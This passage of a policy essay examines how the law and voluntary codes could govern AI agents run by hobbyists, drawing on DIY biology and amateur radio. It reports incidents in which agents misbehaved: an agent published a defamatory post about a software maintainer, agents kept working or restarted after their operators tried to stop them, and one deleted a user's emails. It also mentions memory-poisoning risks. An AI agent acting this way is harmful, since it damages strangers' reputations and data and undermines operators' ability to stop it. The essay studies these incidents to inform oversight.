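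Publishing an agent can make a hobbyist a provider, even if the agent is free. However, someone who uploads an agent to GitHub with no business behind it may not be placing it on the market, which the Act defines as supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity. An open-source licence alone does not remove the transparency duties, although the Act exempts open-source systems from many other rules. The Commission does exempt people who publish only a component, such as a model or a tool. Someone who publishes a skill is therefore probably free of these duties, but someone who publishes a complete, ready-to-run agent may not be.

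The provider's main duty is to design the agent so that people know what they are dealing with. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) highlights the Commission's final wording, under which agents must disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it must build and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Coding agents and social media bots are among the Commission's examples. The duty doesn't cover traffic between agents that no human is meant to see, or messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent.

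The Act is least clear about people who build an agent only for themselves. A system also enters service when someone supplies it "for own use", and the exception for personal use covers only the duties of deployers. On a literal reading, a hobbyist who assembles an agent from a framework and open weights, and runs it under a name of their own, could be a provider who must make it disclose that it is an AI. The Commission's examples of own use are companies and public authorities, and someone who merely installs OpenClaw has a good argument that its developers are the provider. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist on this reading, but someone who has retrained the model and rewritten the framework can't rule it out.

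### Negligence and defamation in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a person harmed by a hobbyist's agent would usually sue under state law. The most general claim is negligence. The victim must show that the operator owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the law compensates. The law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the case would depend on the operator's choices, such as what the agent could access and who checked its work.

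The first obstacle to a negligence claim is establishing a duty of care. People who create a risk of physical harm to others generally owe them such a duty, but courts are much more reluctant to recognise a duty to avoid purely financial losses. Agents mostly cause losses of money, data, time and reputation. Negligence would fit an agent that unlocked a stranger's front door far better than one that removed someone from a gym's waiting list.

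Harm counts as foreseeable if the operator could have foreseen its general kind, even if not the exact way it came about. An operator who lets an agent send email without approval can foresee that it might send something damaging. The operator may still be responsible if someone hijacks the agent. A stranger's crime can relieve the operator of responsibility, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the operator's conduct careless. Leaving an agent's control panel open to the internet is careless because someone might break in, so a break-in would usually not excuse the operator.

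The judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an operator's time is worth $30 an hour and reading a post about a named person takes five minutes, so B is $2.50. If one such post in a thousand would cause a $20,000 loss, P × L is $20, and not reading the post is careless. Reviewing all 48 of an agent's daily checks with the same care would take four hours a day. If only one check in a million would cause the same loss, P × L is two cents per check, far below the $2.50 cost of reviewing it. These figures are invented, but under the formula an operator would probably have to review a few risky actions and could let the agent do the rest unattended.

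A person whose reputation is damaged can sue for defamation. They must prove that a false and damaging statement of fact about them reached someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. Insults and opinions don't count unless they imply false facts. To show fault, public officials since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and later public figures, have had to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence.

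US courts have little experience with defamation by AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed the claim of a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The only recipient of the statement, a journalist, hadn't believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the host could not show damage. The case is only a rough guide to home agents because it concerned a chatbot's private answer. An agent can publish an accusation to the public, who see none of the warnings its operator saw.

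The operator's legal risk increases once somebody complains. Under a long-standing rule, a person who knows about defamatory material on their property and unreasonably fails to remove it can be liable for leaving it up. The classic example is graffiti on the wall of a bar. Courts could well extend this rule to a blog that an operator's agent writes. The operator might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects internet users from liability for what others publish, but that defence looks weak because the operator set up the program that wrote the post.

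### Rules that require intent

Many laws against online misconduct require intent. The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, applies to private individuals, but only if they try to pass a bot off as human to influence a sale or a vote. Neither law fits an operator who made an innocent request and didn't know what the agent would do. In a US case like the gym booking, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that the operator intended the break-in.

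This gap protects people who don't deserve punishment, but it also makes an operator who reads nothing harder to convict than one who checks the logs. Prosecutors can partly close the gap, since a court can infer intent from a personality file or a series of prompts, and some offences require only recklessness. Contract law dealt with the same problem in 1999. Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the deal. Legislators could write similar rules for harms, but convicting people of crimes for what their software does is a more serious step than holding them to its purchases.

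California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is the clearest recent US measure that covers private operators. Under it, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create liability by itself, so the victim must still prove carelessness. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

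Most other US measures do not cover hobbyists. California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day, applies to developers of the largest models. In April 2026, the NSA and allied agencies issued guidance that recommends introducing agents gradually, with monitoring and human oversight, but it is meant for organisations. There seems to be no federal statute written for people who run agents at home.

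### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm even if nobody can show carelessness. US courts apply it to activities such as blasting, and many states apply it to dog bites. Courts would probably not extend it to home agents without legislation. The usual test requires that an activity not be in common use and that it pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes care. Agents rarely cause physical harm, and millions of people use them.

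The best argument for acting is that victims may be unable to get the evidence they need to prove negligence. They have to find out what the operator told the agent, what access it had and who was watching. With a local model, only the operator has those records, and may not have them for long. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Strict liability would make most of these questions irrelevant. It would also discourage pointless risks. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence law gives people a reason to be careful, while strict liability also gives them a reason to do risky things less often.

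However, strict liability would treat a careful operator whose agent was hijacked the same as one who never monitored theirs. Lawful hobbyists would have to pay for attacks they could not prevent, and some would stop running agents. Many individuals also couldn't pay a large judgment, which weakens the incentive to prevent harm. In the United States, strict liability could not cover the best-documented kind of harm, defamation, at least on matters of public concern, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that even a private person must show fault.

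The older common law on dogs may be a better model. An owner became strictly liable only after learning that the animal was dangerous. Under a similar rule for agents, an operator would be liable only for negligence until they received a credible warning, and strictly liable after that for any further harm of the same kind. This would spare the hobbyist whose agent does something surprising once and give operators a strong reason to read complaints, but it would not help the first victim.

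Compulsory insurance is meant to compensate victims when an operator can't pay. Most countries require it for cars, and several German states require it for dogs. Insurers could also do some of the supervision, for example by charging less for agents that wait for approval before making payments. Voluntary cover leaves gaps. A standard US homeowner's policy covers injury and property damage, but cover for defamation usually requires an add-on.

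Compulsory insurance for home-run agents would be hard to price, because insurers need claims data and the public record contains only a handful of incidents. It would also be hard to enforce. Nobody can see from outside whether a home computer is running an agent, the way police can read a car's number plate, so careless people would ignore the requirement and only careful ones would buy the policy. For now, it would make more sense to add agents to household policies as an option.

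### China

Chinese agencies have addressed hobbyists directly. In March 2026, during a surge of OpenClaw installations, a centre under the police ministry warned that many of them were exposed to the internet. On March 22 the national computer emergency response centre and a cybersecurity association published recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud services and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, lists the advice for individuals:

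- Install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, virtual machine or container, and not on an everyday work computer.
- Don't run it with administrator rights.
- Don't store or process sensitive personal data in it.

CGTN (2026) also describes these as recommendations. In April the Chinese industry alliance AIIA published a guide for individuals and companies, with a self-check covering installation through removal.

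Accounts differ on whom China's guide to OpenClaw-type agents is for. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, consulted in the first half of April on a draft titled *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) and issued the final guide on July 1. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guide as supporting individuals and organisations. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) mentions only organisations and files the guide under cybersecurity regulation. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) describes it as written for companies and as requiring a security assessment before use.

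The word "requiring" is probably misleading. *网络安全标准实践指南* (Yao, Hao et al., 2026), a draft from the same series, describes such guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer guidance on applying them. An operator does not break the law merely by ignoring the July guide, but the data and cybersecurity laws behind it are binding.

In May, three central agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. The document calls for a clear boundary between three levels of decision:

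1. Decisions that only the user may make.
2. Decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them.
3. Decisions that the agent may make alone.

Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and have the final say. The Opinions don't sort particular actions into these levels, and Geopolitechs treats where to place payments, file deletion and emails to customers as an open question. Home operators could keep payment decisions for themselves, authorise messages to strangers one at a time and let the agent sort the inbox alone. The scheme is sensible, but it mainly protects users from their own agents and gives no say to strangers the agent writes about.

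The Opinions would also treat low-risk uses more lightly. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the document relies on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Most hobbyists would fall into the second group.

Commentators differ on how much force the document has. Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, while the state news agency Xinhua calls it guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions that prepare for later regulation. Trivium's reading seems right. The text consists mostly of instructions to agencies and companies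 to study, explore or encourage things, and a private operator can't violate an instruction to explore registration platforms for agents.

China has binding rules for individuals, but they aren't specific to agents. Under labelling measures in force since September 2025, users who publish AI-generated content on online platforms must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The Civil Code protects reputation and makes internet users liable for violating other people's rights online. These rules are stricter on individuals than the EU's AI Act, which lets hobbyists post AI-generated content without a label.

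### Singapore

Singapore has chosen to issue detailed advice. IMDA published a case study on OpenClaw on May 14, 2026, drawing on the government's framework for agentic AI and the experience of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It reports that by late April a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high severity and more than ten rated critical. IMDA distinguishes between personal experiments, use inside companies and public-facing services, and it expects stronger safeguards where more is at stake.

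Much of the advice resembles China's, but IMDA goes further on supervision. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything, and enforcing human approval through the system's controls where possible, not only through the prompt. It also says the off switch, the logs and the limits on outgoing traffic should be kept where the agent can't change them. IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can execute commands or use accounts. This is the most direct official advice on unattended operation in the four jurisdictions, although IMDA doesn't define a long period.

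The regulator IMDA assumes that OpenClaw typically sends its data to an outside model, and lists this as a privacy risk. A local model removes that risk, which gives a cautious person one reason to run an open-weight model at home. It does not remove the other risks IMDA describes, such as malicious skills and false instructions planted in the agent's memory.

The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) issued two weeks later, has separate lists of advice for individuals and organisations. The list for individuals has six points, including a low-privilege account, trusted skills, prompt updates, and human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Only the longer list for organisations mentions logging every action and approving messages to outsiders. These two measures are the ones that protect other people, though it is reasonable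 to ask less of hobbyists.

None of this official advice is binding, but a victim who sues for negligence could cite it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. Singapore also has a binding law, the Protection from Harassment Act, that suits harm by agents fairly well. It lets the target of a false statement ask a court to order its removal or correction, which may help more than a long dispute about what the operator intended.

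### The MJ Rathbun case under each regime

The public doesn't know where MJ Rathbun's operator lives, so the table applies each regime as if it governed the case. The results are interpretations, since no court or regulator has ruled on these facts.

| Regime | Likely result for the operator |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably exempt, as an unpaid personal experiment |
| EU data protection law | Probably covered, because the post about Shambaugh was public |
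| US negligence | A weak claim, because the harm was mostly to reputation |
| US defamation | A plausible claim over the invented details, and a stronger one after the complaints |
| Strict liability | No need to prove fault, but *Gertz* would probably bar this for defamation in the United States |
| Chinese binding rules | A duty to label the post if a platform carried it, and possible liability for harm to reputation |
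| Chinese advice of March 2026 | Largely followed: the agent had its own virtual machine and accounts |
| Singapore's advice | Partly followed: good isolation, but little supervision and no approval before publishing |

The EU result could change if prosecutors treated the post as a crime. Defamation is a criminal offence in several member states, including Germany and Italy, and the Commission doesn't regard crime as personal activity. But prosecutors would generally have to prove intent, and the operator denies ordering the attack. The Act's disclosure duty might have helped Shambaugh more than a penalty would, because he would have known whom to contact if the agent had named the person it acted for. However, that duty falls on the provider, and an operator who controls the agent's files can delete the instruction to disclose.

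In a US defamation case, much would depend on whether Shambaugh counts as a public figure. He maintains a widely used program, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't make someone a public figure through the defamation itself. If he is a private person, he would only need to show that the operator was careless. The operator could argue that, before the post went out, nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer. That argument fails for the days afterwards, when the operator knew about the complaints and left the post online.

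## Voluntary codes and the record of community biology

The law mostly applies only after an agent run at home has caused harm, and governments' advice to hobbyists is optional. Hobbyists can also write rules for themselves. Community biologists did so before most governments had decided how to treat them. Around 2010, amateurs in several cities were setting up shared laboratories and learning to alter bacteria, while newspapers asked whether they threatened national security. The amateurs responded in part by writing two codes of ethics.

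### The two codes of 2011

DIYbio.org, a website and mailing list that Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell had started for amateur biologists, organised the drafting. According to its page *Codes*, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics in May 2011, and six American groups met in San Francisco in July. The American groups included Genspace from Brooklyn and BioCurious from Silicon Valley, which became two of the best-known shared laboratories.

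Both codes fit on one page, with ten clauses in the European one and seven in the North American one. They share clauses on transparency, open access, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) adds respect for the environment and a clause on tinkering, which it calls a source of insight and innovation and which is more a defence of the hobby than a duty. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) adds modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), respect for living systems, and responsibility towards them. It also tells practitioners to answer other people's concerns honestly and to remain accountable for upholding the code. The American draft has no clause on accountability. The shared clauses also differ a little in wording, as the European version says biotechnology "must" serve only peaceful purposes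 and the American one says "should".

Both codes have the same safety clause, which reads in full, "Adopt safe practices." Neither code defines safe practices, names anyone to hear complaints or sets a penalty. According to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics*, nobody has formally revised either text since 2011, though DIYbio.org invites groups to adapt them.

Later documents supplied some of the missing detail. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes an ethics document that an international meeting of community biologists adopted in 2019. Its twelve principles are questions, such as "How will we hold each other accountable?" These may be a good way to start a discussion, but they set no requirements that anyone could violate. A 260-page safety handbook followed in 2020. It gives laboratories procedures, including a recommendation that each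 have a person who screens projects.

### What gave the codes force

The codes had practical effect mainly because people needed shared laboratories. Equipment is expensive, and a laboratory that owns it can refuse entry. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports that Genspace's directors assessed every new member and project for safety. If a project was beyond their expertise, they consulted a committee of professors and biosafety officers. Kuiken's *DIYbio* dates the outside advisory board to December 2011, a few months after the San Francisco meeting.

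BioCurious's house rules show how much more specific a laboratory can be than a movement. Mehlman and colleagues reproduce them:

- The laboratory's safety group must see the protocol for every project.
- Members must announce every reagent before bringing it in.
- Work stays at biosafety level 1, the level for organisms that don't normally cause disease, unless the laboratory says otherwise.
- Nobody may take samples from people or inject anything into them.
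- Genetically modified material stays in the laboratory where somebody made it.

Jefferson and colleagues (2014) report in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that every member who did practical work there also had to take a safety course, whatever their education, and that a committee could change or reject an experiment. An outsider can check a member's compliance with most of these rules, but not with "Adopt safe practices".

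Members also saw one another's work. Someone who brought in an undeclared culture had to handle it in front of people who knew what it was and could lose their laboratory if it caused an accident. Landlords and insurers can add conditions too, because a laboratory in rented rooms needs a lease and its operators usually want insurance against claims. But insurance can also be an obstacle, as when the movement's biosafety advice line closed because its liability cover cost too much.

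The FBI gave these groups a reason to organise and someone to call. Its early approach was aggressive, and agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008. From 2009 it sent observers to meetings instead, under an outreach programme led by Special Agent Edward You, and it held multi-day conferences with prominent amateurs in 2011 and 2012. By 2013, according to Grushkin and colleagues, most directors of American community laboratories had a relationship with a local agent. These relationships gave directors someone to tell about a suspicious member and helped agents judge alarmed calls about garage laboratories.

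Having the FBI get to know the directors of community biology labs seems a cheap and sensible form of oversight. But it depended on there being only a few dozen directors, and on trust, which is harder to establish if the same agency may decide to prosecute.

### The Wilson Center survey

Most claims about how well this worked go back to a survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington that had helped organise the 2011 meetings. Between January and March 2013, 359 people answered its online questionnaire. Grushkin and colleagues estimated that the whole community had 3,000 to 4,000 people, so the survey reached roughly a tenth of it. More than four-fifths of the respondents lived in the United States.

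Only 8% worked exclusively at home, while the rest worked at least partly in group spaces, which included university and company laboratories as well as community ones. Nearly three-quarters favoured openness about their work, and 6% preferred privacy. Their experiments were mostly simple. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. Three-quarters wanted no more government oversight at the time, but 43% thought there should be some in future.

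The 8% figure is probably too low. Grushkin and colleagues recruited through the DIYbio message board, the forums of shared laboratories and hackerspaces, and community leaders, so people who worked alone and belonged to no group were unlikely to hear of the survey. They would also be missing from the estimate of the community's size, which was based on DIYbio's subscribers and the laboratories' own guesses. The team was not neutral either, since Grushkin had co-founded Genspace and Bobe helped with the questions. The survey is good evidence that the organised part of the movement was sociable and fairly cautious, but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

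Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks policymakers have made the opposite mistake. She argues in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) that debates about regulating amateur biology tend to ignore how much the laboratories already regulate themselves. She asks whether something unregulated must be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer. These are fair questions about agents too, as the gym booking showed. But her argument depends on people actually carrying out the self-regulation, and in biology those were mostly the staff and members of shared laboratories.

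### The quarrel over Josiah Zayner

The best-known test of the codes came in November 2015, when Josiah Zayner, who runs a company called The ODIN, started a crowdfunding campaign to sell kits for editing genes with CRISPR at home. He didn't need a shared laboratory. The campaign raised almost $34,000 in thirty days and later passed $62,000. Todd Kuiken, who co-wrote the Wilson Center survey, objected in an article that appeared in *Nature* and then in Scientific American as *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?*. He worried that the campaign seemed not to comply with the DIYbio code, and pointed to the way its video showed samples in storage. He did not object to amateurs gaining new abilities.

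When Koeng shared Kuiken's article on the DIYbio mailing list (Koeng 2016, *Governance*), a member called Pieter replied within hours that he thought Zayner's project embodied the spirit of DIYbio better than a code from 2011 did. Kuiken had written that rules would work only if people had developed and agreed on them together. Pieter answered that "together" no longer included everybody five years after the code was written.

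That was one man's opinion in a short thread, but he had a point. According to Grushkin and colleagues, a third of active participants had joined in the second half of 2012, more than a year after the San Francisco meeting. They had no part in writing the code and did not have to accept it to join the movement. The problem would be worse for agents, because OpenClaw grew so fast that a code written by its early users would have been new to nearly everyone it was meant for.

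Zayner went further in 2017, when he injected himself with CRISPR-edited DNA on a live stream in the hope of growing muscle. BioCurious's rules would have forbidden this on its premises. The 2011 codes don't mention self-experimentation, and even if they did, the movement had no membership to revoke. In response, the US Food and Drug Administration stated that selling gene therapy kits for self-administration without its approval was illegal, and in 2019 California required a warning label on them. The label law may have had little effect, since Mehlman and colleagues cite a report that no product on sale met its definition of a kit.

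Fellow amateurs did punish Zayner more mildly, by disowning him. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 practitioners in Canada, Britain and Germany and found that the Canadians in particular were keen to distance themselves from him. One said of Canada's regulators, "I think they recognise we're not Josiah Zayner." Such disapproval protects the reputation of the people who express it, but it is unlikely to restrain someone whose notoriety brings in customers.

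### Whether the codes still hold

The 2011 codes are now more historical documents than rules. According to Mehlman and colleagues, DIYbio.org essentially stopped operating in 2018, so no organization has a clear claim to revise them. The habit of self-regulation has lasted longer. Eireiner found that Canadian practitioners still held it up as an ideal and praised the Public Health Agency of Canada, which had brought them together at summits in 2016 and 2020 without adding new rules. Her two papers appeared in August and December 2025, but the interviews date from 2020 to 2022 and are weak evidence about the movement now.

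Some Canadian interviewees said that further gatekeeping was unnecessary because an amateur could hardly succeed outside the community. This conflicts with Eireiner's finding that home laboratories were a key part of the Canadian scene, and she acknowledges that her sample probably has too few people who work alone. Shared laboratories are also fragile. Montreal's closed its space indefinitely in 2022, and Eireiner reports in *Envisioning grassroots science* (2025) that the British movement has declined since a peak around 2016 and 2017. When a laboratory closes for lack of money, its project review ends too, while some of its former members presumably carry on at home.

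*Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together*, by Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues, includes objections from critics of voluntary codes. These critics say that the codes are too vague to cover everything amateurs do, that people who judge their own projects are biased, and that compliance is likely to be low without oversight and punishment. As evidence, they cite contaminated gene-editing kits and people who injected themselves with home-made Covid-19 vaccines. They want governments to license practitioners and keep a register of projects.

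Mehlman and colleagues considered similar proposals and reached the opposite conclusion. They knew of no dangerous lapses in community laboratories, and they feared that strict rules would drive experimenters to work in secret. But they too found a gap, since someone working alone had nowhere to ask for a safety review except one online platform. They proposed a voluntary review board that could offer liability insurance to those who used it.

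Mehlman and colleagues are probably right about the shared laboratories. But the clean record may owe as much to the difficulty of biology as to the codes. If only 13% of respondents had synthesised a gene, few of them could have done serious damage by accident. That protection weakens as tools improve and people without scientific training take up biology. People now inject themselves with unapproved peptides on the advice of internet forums, and US regulators sent more than fifty warning letters to sellers and compounders in 2024 and 2025. Technical difficulty has never offered the same protection against harm from agents run at home. MJ Rathbun's operator only needed to know how to set the agent up.

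### What could take the place of the shared laboratory

An agent's operator can work without laboratory equipment or colleagues, using a computer already in the house and software and weights that are free to download. Few people in the Wilson Center survey worked only at home, but the great majority of agent operators probably do. Several institutions could take over part of the community laboratory's role, but each has only some of the laboratory's powers.

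A club with its own hardware would come closest to a community biology lab. Hobbyists could jointly buy a machine big enough for the largest open-weight models, which few could afford alone. The club could then do as Genspace did and ask what an agent was for, require logs and withdraw access from a member who ignored complaints. Members would have a reason to care how others used the machine, since the internet connection would be in the club's name. But renting a large model from a company is easier than joining a club, and a small one at home is good enough for sorting email. People who chose open weights for privacy may also dislike other members reading their logs.

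The developers of an agent framework reach far more people than a shared laboratory did. They can't refuse anyone, because users can copy and change open-source code, but they choose the default settings, which most users don't change. A default that holds back posts about named people would apply even to careless operators who have never read a code of ethics. A shared laboratory had more power over someone determined to ignore the rules, because it could deny them access.

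Skill marketplaces and user forums come closer to having members. ClawHub can remove a skill or an account, and a forum can refuse to help people who won't say how they supervise their agents. Neither can see what an agent does after installation. People who receive an agent's work can also set norms, as matplotlib's maintainers did when they required a human behind every contribution. The rule was clear and the sanction immediate. It kept MJ Rathbun's code out of the project, but the agent could still write about Shambaugh elsewhere.

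The FBI's outreach would transfer more easily. A police or cybersecurity agency could give the maintainers of large frameworks and the moderators of their forums a named contact, and invite them to meetings to discuss each side's concerns. This would cost little and require nothing of ordinary hobbyists, but it would help only when operators talked to others, such as when a forum member boasted about an attack.

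Experience with Covid-19 research suggests how a code could reach people who work separately. Just One Giant Lab, an online platform for amateur researchers, set up a biosafety board and wrote guidelines in 2020. The board only gave advice, partly because its members worried about liability if they approved a project that went wrong. But the platform gave out small grants, and applicants had to confirm that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. In later interviews with a dozen project members, nearly everyone who knew of the guidelines had received a grant, though none described using them. Still, operators are more likely to read a code if it comes with something they want, such as a place in a marketplace or cheaper insurance. American model rocketry associations already offer their members liability insurance.

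### Agents that correct one another

Some readers of Moltbook have hoped that norms might emerge there without any of this. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents to see whether agents challenged risky instructions. They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one term such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They classed a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky".

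Most comments fit none of the categories. Warnings were more common under action-inducing posts than under other posts, endorsements were slightly less common, and insults were rare under both kinds of post. Manik and Wang interpret this as selective social regulation without human oversight.

The keyword method supports only weak conclusions. It counts both a recipe for stealing passwords and a suggestion to use shorter titles as action-inducing. If one agent writes "you must not install this skill" and another replies "agreed, it's unsafe", the reply counts as a challenge to a risky instruction, although the two agents agree. Manik and Wang acknowledge that keywords miss context, and that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction or was stopped by a warning. There was only about one comment for every seven posts, so most posts can't have received any correction.

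The study is even weaker evidence of norms among operators. Language models learn in training to urge caution, and a warning on Moltbook may reflect only that training. Many of these agents may have run on commercial models, whose developers put a lot of work into this training, while an "uncensored" local model might show no such caution. Li's analysis of posting times suggests that some comments may have come from people, but Manik and Wang treat all of the content as the agents' own. A warning that an operator dictated would be evidence of a human norm, but their data can't distinguish it from the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents on the site tended to ignore general advice, so even sincere warnings have little force there.

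### Four clauses as checks an operator could run

A code for operators would be more useful if it resembled BioCurious's house rules more than the 2011 drafts. Some of the old clauses can't be turned into practices that anyone could check; for example, no test shows whether an operator knows that they don't know everything. Four clauses of the European code lead to practices that a hobbyist could check at home without an inspector. The practices and tests below are a proposal, and nobody has tried them as a set.

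| Clause | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The agent's profiles and emails give a contact address that a person reads | Write to it from an unrelated account and see whether the message reaches the operator within a day |
| Safety | The operator can stop the agent from a phone, and the agent can't restart itself | Stop it during a long, harmless task, then wait until after its next scheduled check |
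| Transparency | The agent says that it is an AI, and a log of everything it sends sits where it can't edit the file | Choose a day last week and list every message, post and purchase from the log alone |
| Community | A complaint pauses the agent's public posts until the operator has read it | Ask a friend to complain, and see whether the posts stop |

The waiting period in the safety test matters because agents are built to keep going. An operator who closes Hermes may find it working again after a restart. Trying the test on a task that didn't involve her inbox could have shown Summer Yue that she couldn't stop her agent from a phone. In the log test, many operators who tried to reconstruct a day from last week would find nothing, because OpenClaw's default logs don't survive a restart.

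The complaint rule is the hardest to get right. If the model decides what counts as a complaint, the rule is only another instruction in the prompt. It would be firmer if code paused the agent whenever any message reached the contact address. Strangers could then pause an agent for fun, which would be a serious flaw in a business but is tolerable in a hobby, where a day's pause does little harm. In the MJ Rathbun case, such a pause could have shortened the episode by days.

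The contact address need not reveal a legal name. If the operator had listed one under a stable pseudonym, Shambaugh could have used it to ask for the post to be taken down. Without it, he could only appeal to the public. None of the four practices depends on which model the agent uses, so they would suit an agent running on local weights as well as one running on Claude.

A framework could run several of these tests itself. For example, OpenClaw's guided set-up could have the operator stop the agent once from a phone before letting it run unattended. This would reach people who never visit a forum, but not those who skip the step or remove it from the code, as MJ Rathbun's operator might well have done.

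The law could give operators a further reason to take part. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that courts should presume an experimenter acted reasonably if a review board had approved the project and the experimenter had followed its advice. A similar presumption could protect an operator who had run the four tests and kept the results. The law might also deter people from signing the code, because an operator who signed it and then ignored it would have given any victim a written list of precautions the operator knew about and didn't take.

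## Licensing the operator as amateur radio does

A hobbyist who ignores a voluntary code usually loses nothing, but amateur radio has binding rules. In the United States, nobody may transmit on the amateur bands without a federal licence, and a licensed person is responsible for whatever a station sends. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces these rules, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amateur Radio Service* (1989), usually called Part 97. Like people who run AI agents at home, amateurs use home equipment that reaches strangers, and some of their stations run day and night with nobody present.

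### Examinations and licence classes

As of June 2026, a newcomer can earn three classes of licence: Technician, General and Amateur Extra. The Technician exam has 35 questions, and the candidate must answer 26 correctly. General requires a second exam of the same length, and Amateur Extra requires a third with 50 questions and a pass mark of 37. Examiners draw the questions for each exam from a published pool at least ten times as large as the exam, so a candidate can study every possible question beforehand.

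Other amateurs give the exams, unpaid except for expenses. At least three of them run each session, and they may not test their own relatives. Organisations that have a written agreement with the FCC accredit the examiners and forward the results. The FCC can order a licensee to retake an exam and can cancel the licence of anyone who doesn't turn up.

Operators with a higher class of licence may use more frequencies. Technicians may use all the amateur bands from 50 MHz upwards, which mostly carry local signals, but only four segments of the shortwave bands that reach other continents. On those segments they are limited to 200 watts, compared with the usual limit of 1,500 watts. On the 20-metre band, which is popular for long-distance contacts, Technicians may not transmit, General licensees may use 250 of the 350 kilohertz, and Amateur Extra licensees may use all of it.

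Experienced hobbyists could run a cheap exam for agent operators, as they do in amateur radio, by writing the questions and testing newcomers. But an exam only filters out people who don't know the risks, and Summer Yue lost her emails even though she knew them. The questions would also become outdated faster than those in radio, where the physics stays the same. OpenClaw, for example, replaced its heartbeat about a year after its release.

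### Who answers for a transmission

By law, an amateur station must send its call sign at the end of each communication and at least every ten minutes during one. The call sign matches an entry in the FCC's licence database, where the licensee must keep a working email address. The licensee can lose the licence if emails from the FCC bounce.

Every station also needs a control operator while it transmits, the licensed person responsible for seeing that the station follows the rules. If the owner lets another amateur operate the station, both are equally responsible. The FCC presumes that the owner was the control operator unless the station's records show otherwise.

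That presumption would simplify cases like MJ Rathbun's. Under a rule like the one in Part 97, the operator would be responsible for the post about Shambaugh whether or not they had ordered it, and an order would affect only the severity of the penalty. The operator is also the only person who could have kept a record of what happened, which makes the presumption fairer.

### Stations that run with nobody present

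Part 97 distinguishes three ways of controlling a station. Under local control the operator works the equipment directly, and under remote control through a link. In both cases the operator must be at the controls. Under automatic control nobody needs to be there, because "devices and procedures" keep the station within the rules.

Automatic control is an exception. Only the kinds of station that the rules name may use it:

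- **Repeaters** receive a signal and send it out again on another channel, usually to extend its range.
- **Beacons** send a signal so that others can study how radio waves travel. An unattended beacon must stay on certain frequencies. Any beacon may use at most 100 watts and one channel per band from the same place.
- **Auxiliary stations** are links between particular points within a group of cooperating stations.
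- **Digital stations** exchange data. On the higher frequencies and in a few shortwave segments they may start transmissions unattended. On other data frequencies they may only answer a station that has a person in control, and their signal may be no wider than 500 hertz.

Under the restriction on digital stations, two unattended stations can't start a conversation with each other outside the segments set aside for them. An equivalent rule for agents would have cut short the nine-day exchange between two of Shapira's agents.

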